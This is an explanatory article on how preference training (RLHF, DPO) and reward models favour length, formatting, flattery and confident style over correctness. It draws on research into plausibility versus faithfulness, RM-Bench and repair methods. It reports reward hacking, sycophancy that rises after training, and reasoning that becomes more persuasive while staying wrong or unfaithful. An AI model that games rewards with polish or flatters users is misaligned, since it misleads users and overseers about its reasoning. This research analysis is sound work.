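# Preference training that improves the look of reasoning without changing the answer

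## What preference training is, and what it means for only the appearance of reasoning to change

Preference training teaches a language model from comparisons. People, or another model standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like the one chosen. Developers rely on it for qualities that are hard to state as rules, such as helpfulness, tone or clarity. It also shapes how a model sets out its reasoning, which can come to look much better while the model keeps giving the same answers.

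A model might be asked how much twelve pens cost if a pack of three costs £2. One response reads "12 ÷ 3 = 4 packs, 4 × 2 = 8, so £8." Another restates the question, puts "find the number of packs" and "find the total cost" under separate headings, gives a reason for each step, checks that £8 buys four packs, and ends with £8 in bold. The arithmetic is the same in both, but a person comparing them may well prefer the second. Training on many such choices will teach the model to write that way without teaching it to divide.

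### Where preference training sits

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). When a user asks for the capital of France, a base model may continue with more questions about capitals. Post-training teaches it to answer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the question-and-answer format by imitating example responses token by token. In preference training, it learns from comparisons in which one whole response is rated better than another. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, makes the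 same division according to what each method teaches. The first teaches form, the second teaches taste as assessed by a learned judge, and the third teaches judgment as tested by a program.

An outcome reward comes from a program that checks only the final number, so the wording of the reasoning doesn't directly affect it. In preference training, the judge compares whole responses and can prefer one for its presentation alone.

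The balance between the stages has shifted over time. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), the model behind the standard early recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 with its training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the smaller version was trained on about 2.3 million worked examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts with checkable answers.

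Some developers skip the preference stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from supervised fine-tuning to training with checkable rewards, on the grounds that a program could check the answer to every training prompt and that noise from a learned judge might have outweighed the signal. This approach doesn't work when no program can check the answer, as with most advice and most moral questions.

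Lambert says preference training mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capability, but argues strongly against the idea that post-training as a whole is cosmetic. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this view, reporting gains at each of the three post-training stages, including preference training.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The older form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts by fitting a reward model, usually a language model with a small added component that outputs one number for a whole response. The link between those numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. For a prompt *x* and two responses *y*₁ and *y*₂ with rewards *R*, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

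$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the model means adjusting *R* to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Both pen solutions end in £8, so any difference in reward that the reward model learns from that pair must come from the text around the answer.

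The formula also assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale of quality. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the mathematics, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that real preferences can form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when different qualities decide different comparisons.

With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, written π, to earn high rewards without straying too far from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage:

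$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the model writes to prompts from a dataset *D*. The second subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of π_ref. The number β sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point even when moving away would increase the reward. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a model optimized too heavily against it can score well with bad responses. The reward *R* is a single score for the whole response, and the objective has no separate terms for the reasoning and the answer.

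Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. In the objective's known best solution, each response's original probability rises or falls according to its reward. Rearranging this relation expresses the reward in terms of the ratio between the new model's probability for a response and the old model's. Substituting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that developers can apply directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

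Preferences can come from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare responses in a person's place. Lambert reproduces a widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. Under this prompt, the judge must weigh accuracy as one of six criteria, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must also ignore length and give a short explanation before its verdict. A generative reward model likewise writes out reasons before it scores or compares responses.

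Other pairs involve no judgment of the individual responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, for part of Olmo 3's preference data, the preferred response came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a model about a fiftieth of that size.

### Separating the rationale from the answer

A response that contains reasoning has two parts, *y* = (*r*, *a*), where *r* is the rationale and *a* is the answer. A rationale written step by step before the answer is called a chain of thought. A model can also answer first and explain afterwards. Because a model generates each token based on the tokens before it, an answer may depend on a chain of thought but can't depend on an explanation that follows it.

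Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so one question can produce different rationales and different answers on different runs. Any comparison has to look at how often each occurs. Let *p*₀ stand for the probabilities before training and *p*₁ for those after. Training has produced a change of appearance on question *x* when

$$p_1(r \mid x) \neq p_0(r \mid x) \quad\text{while}\quad p_1(a \mid x) = p_0(a \mid x),$$

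where the probability of an answer adds up all the responses that end in it, whatever their reasoning. Suppose a model gives £8 for the pens in 90 runs out of 100 and £24 in the other ten, having multiplied twelve by two. After training it uses headings and a closing check in nearly every run, and still gives £8 ninety times and £24 ten times. The rationales have moved and the answers have not. The ten wrong solutions now have headings too.

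A pattern like this is a sign of decoupling, meaning that the rationale and the answer vary independently. Equal accuracy before and after training is weaker evidence, so the answers have to be compared question by question. A model that starts getting fifty questions right and fifty others wrong keeps the same score, even though a hundred of its answers have changed.

The definition is also minimal, because it requires only that the text change while the conclusions stay the same. The new text may or may not be better reasoning.

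### Plausible, correct, faithful

"Better reasoning" can mean at least three things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Much later work follows this distinction. Correctness is separate from both, and means that the steps are true and support the conclusion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines plausibility as the appearance of coherence, whether or not the underlying reasoning is valid.

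Any of the three can improve alone. In the pen example, only plausibility improves, because the plain steps were already right and the headings do not change how the model arrived at £8.

Reasoning can become more correct without becoming more convincing or more faithful. A model asked for the larger solution of *x*² = 5*x* might divide both sides by *x* and get 5. The answer is right, but the step is unsound because *x* could be zero. Factoring instead gives *x*(*x* − 5) = 0, with solutions 0 and 5, so the answer is again 5. A reader who missed the gap in the first version will find both equally convincing. If the model recalled the answer from similar exercises both times, the second version is no more faithful than the first.

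*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses a hypothetical case to illustrate faithfulness. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and explains the prediction by white blood cell count and serotonin level, but it relied on the number of days since the last appointment. An explanation that cited the number of days would be more faithful, but it would be less convincing to a doctor and no more medically sound.

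A rationale can be correct and convincing but still mislead readers about the model. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered no.

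The same study measured how often such expectations hold. People read an explanation and inferred how the model would answer related questions, and the researchers counted how often its answers matched. Across four explanations of the same input, the match rate had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanation (0.012 on one measure, 0.021 on another). Noisy ratings do not explain this, because the raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. Having the model reason before answering did not clearly raise the match rate. Chen and colleagues infer that training on human approval may not produce explanations that predict a model's behavior, though they did not train a model to test this.

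*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports evidence pointing the other way. It tested faithfulness by activation patching, which alters a model's internal states to see what its output depends on, and used GPT-4o to grade plausibility. Faithfulness and plausibility rose together, and larger and instruction-tuned models tended to do well on both, although the sample was small and the paper urges caution. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, since more capable models could write explanations that are both more faithful and more plausible, even if picking the most convincing of several explanations for one question doesn't improve faithfulness.

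The tests also measure different things. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that every available measure is a proxy with its own assumptions and that conclusions can therefore vary across tasks and models.

Before RLHF became common, Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need one. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. A preference label may also reflect correctness, to the extent that the reader checks the steps, but it gives no direct information about faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues go further and argue that RLHF in effect optimizes for plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness. They support this with illustrations, not a training experiment.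 They also grant that users sometimes need plausibility. For example, a student who asks for 5! is better served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than by a truthful report that the model had memorized the number.

### What training can do to a response

Preference training can change a model's responses to a question in several ways, and one training run may produce all of these changes across different questions.

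| Result | Answers | Rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Better answers | Right more often | Usually change as well |
| Sounder reasoning | Unchanged | Fewer false or unsupported steps |
| Better presentation only | Unchanged | The same steps in clearer or more fluent wording |
| More persuasive errors | Unchanged, wrong ones included | Mistakes remain and are harder for a reader to notice |

Preference training can also change answers in unwanted ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model sides with the user, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Because preference training can change a model's conclusions, finding that it left them unchanged in one case doesn't show that it will do so in others.

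An unchanged answer also doesn't show that the reasoning improved only in appearance. If a model asked for the larger solution of *x*² = 5*x* used to divide both sides by *x* and now factors, it still answers 5, but training has corrected a flaw in its method. A test that records only final answers will score this change the same as the new headings on the pen problem. The correction affects the answer when the question asks for the smaller solution, 0, which factoring gives but division by *x* loses, however smoothly the model introduces the step.

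## How style gets into the reward, and how far it can be taken out

Preference training can correct a faulty step or only add headings to it, depending on what earns a high reward. The reward is based on the judgments of raters, who often work quickly. They can see length, formatting and a confident tone at a glance, but finding a false claim or an invalid step takes effort.

### From the rater to the reward model

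Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate the quality of 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. Another group marked ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusing the request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and statements that misrepresented the source lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is full agreement), which the researchers attributed to the effort of checking facts.

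In a second experiment, the researchers told models to sound assertive or cautious, hid the instruction from the crowdworkers rating the texts, and checked a sample for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more in assertive texts. They thought cautious texts contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers' own check found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness correlated with quality scores at 0.68, but people may reward confidence or may perceive confidence in answers that are good for other reasons. The additional errors missed in assertive texts are stronger evidence that tone affects people's judgment.

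Labels like these become a reward through the Bradley–Terry formula, which can turn a slight tendency among raters into a fixed rule. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but raters chose the longer answer in 60% of the labeled pairs. The formula then fits the labels best when the longer answer's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If two new answers would otherwise score the same, the longer one always scores higher. A language model trained on this reward can raise its score on any prompt by writing more.

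Real datasets have imbalances of about this size. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a count in which the longer response was preferred in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. The count comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of the problem. The researchers ran RLHF on long answers with human labels, technical answers ranked by upvotes, and dialogues with machine-made labels, and rewards rose in all three. When they compared only responses of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the gain remained for the long answers, 27% for the dialogues and 53% for the technical answers.

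They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when the response is *L* tokens long. An LLM judge compared the results with the model's responses before RLHF. The length formula won 56% of comparisons on the long answers, 59% on the technical answers and 64% on the dialogues, while ordinary RLHF won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judge may have favored length too, which would flatter both methods. But length alone doesn't explain the wins. When the researchers simply picked the longest of eight responses from the starting model, they got longer text on the long answers and dialogues but lower win rates. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model ruled out padding and repetition, so training had to lengthen responses with more description.

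### LLM judges and the weight they give to style

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and separate scores for completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the evaluated models, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall verdict, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

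A correlation of 0.999 doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts. Correctness also correlated closely with the verdicts, and a judge that favors a response overall may score it highly on every criterion. Changing the responses gives better evidence. The researchers made one type of change at a time to all of the highest-scoring model's responses and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again after each change.

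| Change made to every response | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The changes differ in size, since one false fact may take up a few words of a long response while sarcasm runs through all of it. Compression can also remove detail that a reader wanted, even though the instructions said to keep every factual claim. The test used only one judge and one model's responses. Even so, a score that falls by only 13% when every response contains a serious error is a poor guide to accuracy.

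Whole benchmarks show a similar gap. In a comparison of eight leading models, the judge's ranking on Arena-Hard-Auto correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, where people choose between anonymous responses. It correlated at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, which score answers against known correct ones. LiveBench and HELM correlated with each other at 0.94. With only eight models, these correlations are rough estimates.

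To see which training stage improves what, Feuer and colleagues combined 19 existing tests with known answers into SOS-Bench (for "Substance Outweighs Style"), which covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. In supervised fine-tuning, larger datasets and more varied prompts raised the scores. Adding DPO to three of the resulting models, all with 8 billion parameters, had these effects, in percentage points:

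| Supervised dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The changes in instruction following fall within the margin of error, while the losses in world knowledge mostly exceed it. The Magpie model became noticeably safer, so DPO did more than change the style. Still, in all three runs the judge's score rose more than four times as much as any other measure. All three used the same preference dataset, and some alternatives to DPO did better in the same setup.

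These judges date from 2024, and current models are much more capable, but the problem still appeared in tests published in 2025. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on pairs of responses in which one flattered the user. The models chose the flattering response about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Fein and colleagues that found persistent biases toward length, flattery and other features in five reward models, including the recent Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

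### Setting style against correctness

Ordinary benchmarks for reward models can't measure how much the models rely on style, because the better response in each pair often comes from a stronger model and looks better too. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the same model to write both the correct and the incorrect response in most cases. In one example, a reward model gives 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false but lowers the reward only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false version raises its reward to 4.66. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the longer false sentence would beat the true one about 54% of the time.

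RM-Bench contains three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons for every prompt.

| | Incorrect: short | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
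| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

If a reward model adds *c* for correctness and *s* for the richer style, the correct response leads by *c* + *s* in an Easy comparison, by *c* in a Normal one and by *c* − *s* in a Hard one. If *s* is larger than *c*, the model gets the Hard comparison wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The one with the best overall score, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, chose the correct response in 89.0% of Easy comparisons, 74.7% of Normal ones and 46.6% of Hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. Its accuracy on Hard comparisons in mathematics and code was about 30%. Several other models scored above 50% on Hard comparisons overall. One of them scored 69.4% on Hard but only 57.5% on Easy, which suggests a bias toward plain responses. A high Hard score alone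 therefore doesn't show that style has no effect on a reward model's choices.

Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B reward model scores correctness and verbosity separately, but this didn't solve the problem either. In mathematics and code, its correctness scores for right and wrong responses overlapped heavily. The scores clearly separated right from wrong only on the safety prompts, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other grants it.

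These biases seem to carry over to the language models trained with the reward models. Across four reward models, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the trained language models' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The result is suggestive, but the sample was small (*p* = 0.07).

### Changing one feature at a time

RM-Bench varies length and formatting together with correctness. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features separately: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used counterfactual pairs, two versions of one response that differ mainly in a single feature. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

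For each pair *i*, let Δ*ᵢ* be the reward of the version with more of the feature minus the reward of the other. Let *hᵢ* be 1 if most of three human raters preferred the version with more of it, and 0 otherwise. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i>0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big|\mathbf{1}[\Delta_i>0]-h_i\big|.$$

Skew is how often the reward model picks the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. Both measures are needed because a reward model and a group of people can each pick the flattering version half the time, but in different pairs.

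Four reward models trained on the same Skywork data picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over the five features, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. This miscalibration exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% for lists, which people liked nearly as much as the models did. Some of the disagreement must come from the human labels, because a majority vote of three people is noisy when opinion is evenly divided.

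The training data showed some of the same preferences, but more weakly. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used a list, raters had preferred it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. On the counterfactual pairs, the amount of a feature had a slight negative correlation with human preference (−0.12 on average) but a positive one with the reward model's preference (+0.36). This fits the length bonus calculation, in which a small imbalance can decide every comparison where nothing else separates the two responses.

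Preference data can also favor habits that nobody thought to test for. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that computational linguistics papers used the phrase "rather than" about seven times as often in 2026 as in 2019. Two recent GPT models used it even more often when they wrote papers from real titles and abstracts. In two datasets with human labels, a response containing the phrase had higher odds of winning than one of equal length without it, by 37% in one dataset and 24% in the other. The increase was 9% in a dataset labeled by GPT-4o, and a dataset labeled by GPT-4 showed no increase.

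The researchers then gave four Skywork-Reward-V2 models sentences from real papers. The models scored a sentence higher with its original "rather than" clause than with a neutral clause of the same length in 67–71% of cases. The clauses also differed in content, so the contrast may not explain all of this. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training spread the habit, because a rater who sees one response may see the contrast as a sign of care and can't notice it recurring through a whole paper. Their most direct test does not support this. When three successive versions of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, wrote papers, the phrase was no more common after preference training than before it.

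### When a preference for style is reasonable

Some of these preferences serve readers well. Numbered steps make a calculation easier to follow and check, and few people want sarcasm from an assistant. Singhal and colleagues point out that a longer response may be more informative. Style can also be evidence of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues checked the texts in their study themselves and found fewer factual errors in those with more complex language.

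When two responses are equally correct, the clearer one should be preferred, so a repair doesn't have to bring *s*, the bonus for style, down to zero. The bonus does harm when it outweighs the penalty for an error, or when the reward model can't detect errors at all, because training can then raise the reward only by improving presentation.

### Repairing the reward

The simplest fix is to balance the data so that longer responses win as often as they lose. Singhal and colleagues tried this on all three of their datasets. For the long answers, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting held-out preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%. Some loss is expected when the held-out labels favor length too, but accuracy this close to chance suggests that the model had learned little besides a preference for length. For the dialogues,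 balancing lowered accuracy by seven points and barely changed the correlation. A form of data augmentation worked better, cutting the correlation by a third to a half without reducing accuracy on any dataset.

They also tried to control length during reinforcement learning, for instance by penalizing long responses. Training with the penalty failed on two of the three datasets, and where the controls worked, responses were still longer than before RLHF. DPO has no separate reward model to correct, and is itself sensitive to length.

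Bharadwaj and colleagues used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds examples that break the link between a feature and winning. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original preference label. They then fine-tuned a reward model on these pairs, in which a response with added jargon, for example, repeatedly loses. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, hardly changed.

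Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not favored these features more than people did and the new pairs pushed the models too far against them. The method also reuses the original raters' choices as the preferred responses, so if a rater chose a response with an invalid step, the new pair repeats the mistake.

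*Patterning in Practice* reweights the existing pairs without adding any. Its authors first train a reward model in the ordinary way. They then sample many slightly different versions of its parameters that fit the data about as well, and record how each version does on every training pair and on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. If the versions that fit a certain pair well tend to do badly on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should make Hard performance worse. Collecting these estimates for all 74,508 pairs gives a matrix χ̂, with a row for each level of difficulty and a column for each pair. The new weight of pair *j* is

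$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,\big(\hat{\chi}^{\dagger}\, d\mu\big)_j, \qquad d\mu = (2,\,-1,\,-2).$$

The target *dμ* asks for a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on Normal and Hard ones. The pseudo-inverse χ̂† finds the smallest reweighting that should produce this shift, and α sets its strength. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the winner and the loser. They then trained a new reward model on the reweighted data. Its accuracy on RM-Bench changed as follows, averaged over five runs:

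| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 87.6% → 73.6% | 70.6% → 69.1% | 42.4% → 56.6% |
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 73.2% → 74.3% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 60.6% → 58.4% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 52.2% → 52.9% | 29.1% → 29.4% |

In chat, Easy and Hard accuracy ended up almost equal, so style had nearly stopped affecting the verdicts on balance. In code, nothing changed.

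The reweighting cut Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. A full answer to these questions should beat a short refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. Restoring the weights of those pairs recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each kind of prompt, avoided the large drop but raised Hard accuracy by 10.2 points instead of 14.2.

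The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so the gain may not carry over fully to other tests. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, another benchmark they consulted when choosing settings. The method also needs a lot of computation, about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, although the same weights also worked for a smaller and a larger model of the same family. Wang and colleagues compare it with SteerRM, a 2026 method that suppresses a reward model's internal features for Markdown without retraining. SteerRM raised Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points. Developers more often collect and filter more data. For Skywork-Reward-V2, they selected 26 million pairs from 40 million.

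*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model to base its verdict on the differences that matter. The model first lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and decoration count as immaterial unless the user asked for them. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, assesses both responses on each one, and picks a winner. A larger model wrote the training examples. The larger model was given the list of differences but not the responses when it drafted the criteria, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify a preferred response.

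Reinforcement learning then uses the product of two rewards:

$$R = R_{\text{out}} \times R_{\text{align}}.$$

*R*_out is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. *R*_align measures how much of a reference list of material differences and criteria the model's statements cover. Each statement can match only one item on the list, and statements beyond a set number don't count, so vague claims and long lists don't raise the score. A wrong verdict gets no reward, even if the reasons sound good.

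Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4%, but it also raised the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence from 11.5% to 21.6% and lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%. Decoupling therefore occurred in the reward model itself, whose verdicts improved on one test while its reasons for them got worse. The full method cut the rate of unsupported correct verdicts to 5.1% and raised RM-Bench accuracy to 76.1%. Another language model generated the reference lists, which were then filtered for agreement with human labels, so a match shows agreement with that model's reasons but doesn't guarantee that they are sound.

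The method also helped when the researchers used its verdicts to choose DPO pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares responses, rose from 36.2% to 42.5%. With pairs chosen by an ordinary Skywork reward model instead, it rose to 41.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on RIGHTDIFF.

### A reward that ignores style may still miss a bad step

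Taking style out of a reward model doesn't make it better at checking reasoning. In the simple sum, a repair can shrink *s* without changing *c*. The Normal comparisons in RM-Bench measure *c* directly, because both responses have the same style. After patterning, the reward model was right in 58.4% of these comparisons in mathematics and 52.9% in code, about the same as before. Even with no bias toward length or formatting, its accuracy at picking the working program would have been close to chance.

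RIGHTDIFF does better on content, averaging 75.9% in mathematics and 63.2% in code across all nine style pairings. In mathematics it scores well below JudgeLRM (86.4%), a judge built on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained to reason before giving its verdict. Being able to work out the answer may help a judge in mathematics more than being told which differences to ignore.

Even a perfect score on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs would not show that a judge checks the reasoning. Each pair sets a response with the right final answer against one with a wrong answer, so a judge could choose correctly every time, whatever the style, by solving the problem itself and reading only the last line. Given two equally long and equally plain solutions of *x*² = 5*x* that both report 5 as the larger root, that judge would have no reason to prefer the one that factors to the one that divides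 by *x*, which is invalid because *x* could be 0. To reward the valid step, developers need a signal that depends on the steps.

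## Why training can change the wording and leave the answer alone

Training with a reward that favors correct answers can still greatly improve a model's presentation while barely changing its answers. Training shifts a feature of the responses by an amount that depends on how much the feature raises the reward and how often the model's responses already have it. The objective behind RLHF and DPO is simple enough that we can calculate both effects.

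### What the reward does to each response

The objective's best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that depends on its reward and on β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$p_1(y\mid x) = \frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

Dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7 when β = 1 and by 7.4 when β = 0.5.

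Suppose a model answers the same question many times. Its response is polished in 30% of runs and correct in 60%, and polished responses are correct no more often than plain ones. The reward model gives 2 points for polish and 0.2 for a correct answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a polished response would beat an equally correct plain one 88% of the time, and a correct response would beat an equally polished wrong one 55% of the time.

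Because the rewards for polish and correctness are added together and the two features are independent, we can calculate each probability separately. The odds of polish start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. With β = 1, training multiplies them by *e*², or 7.4, which raises them to 3.2, a probability of 76%. Training multiplies the odds of a correct answer, which start at 1.5, by *e*^0.2, or 1.22, which gives a probability of 65%.

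| Share of responses | Before | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 18% | 49% | 66% |
| Polished and wrong | 12% | 27% | 30% |
| Plain and correct | 42% | 16% | 3% |
| Plain and wrong | 28% | 8% | 1% |
| **All polished** | 30% | 76% | 96% |
| **All correct** | 60% | 65% | 69% |

Polished wrong answers more than double, even though the reward model scores correct answers higher and wrong answers become less common overall. At β = 0.5, nearly all the remaining wrong answers are polished.

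Training also changes the answers, but less than it changes the style. With β = 0.1, the same reward would bring correctness to 92%. Developers can't simply lower β to reach that level, because the penalty also protects against the reward model's mistakes.

A large reward for correctness may not change the answers much either. If the model gets a harder question right in 0.1% of runs, a reward of 2 for correctness raises that to about 0.7% with β = 1. The same reward raised the share of polished responses from 30% to 76%. Most models can already write in many styles, but on a given question they may reach the same wrong answer almost every time.

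### When the answers move too

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for how much any feature shifts. If a fraction *p* of the responses to a question have the feature before training, the change in that fraction is

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z(x)},$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*R*/β) among the starting model's responses with the feature, and *m*₀ is the average among those without it. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero when the model nearly always or nearly never shows the feature, as with the harder question.

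Training can change how responses look without changing the share that end in £8. That share stays the same if responses ending in £8 have the same average factor as all other responses. This can happen even if the reward model scores some responses much higher than others, provided that the features it rewards are equally common among right and wrong answers.

If polish and correctness are related, rewarding polish also changes how often the answers are correct. In each row below, 30% of the responses are polished and 60% are correct at the start, the rewards are still 2 and 0.2, and β = 1. The rows differ only in how often the polished responses are correct.

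| Polished responses that are correct, before training | All responses that are correct, after training |
|---|---|
| 40% | 52% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 80% | 77% |

In the first row, accuracy falls by eight points even though the reward model favors correct answers. In the last row, accuracy rises by 17 points, mostly because of the reward for polish. Accuracy would still reach 73% there with no reward for correctness.

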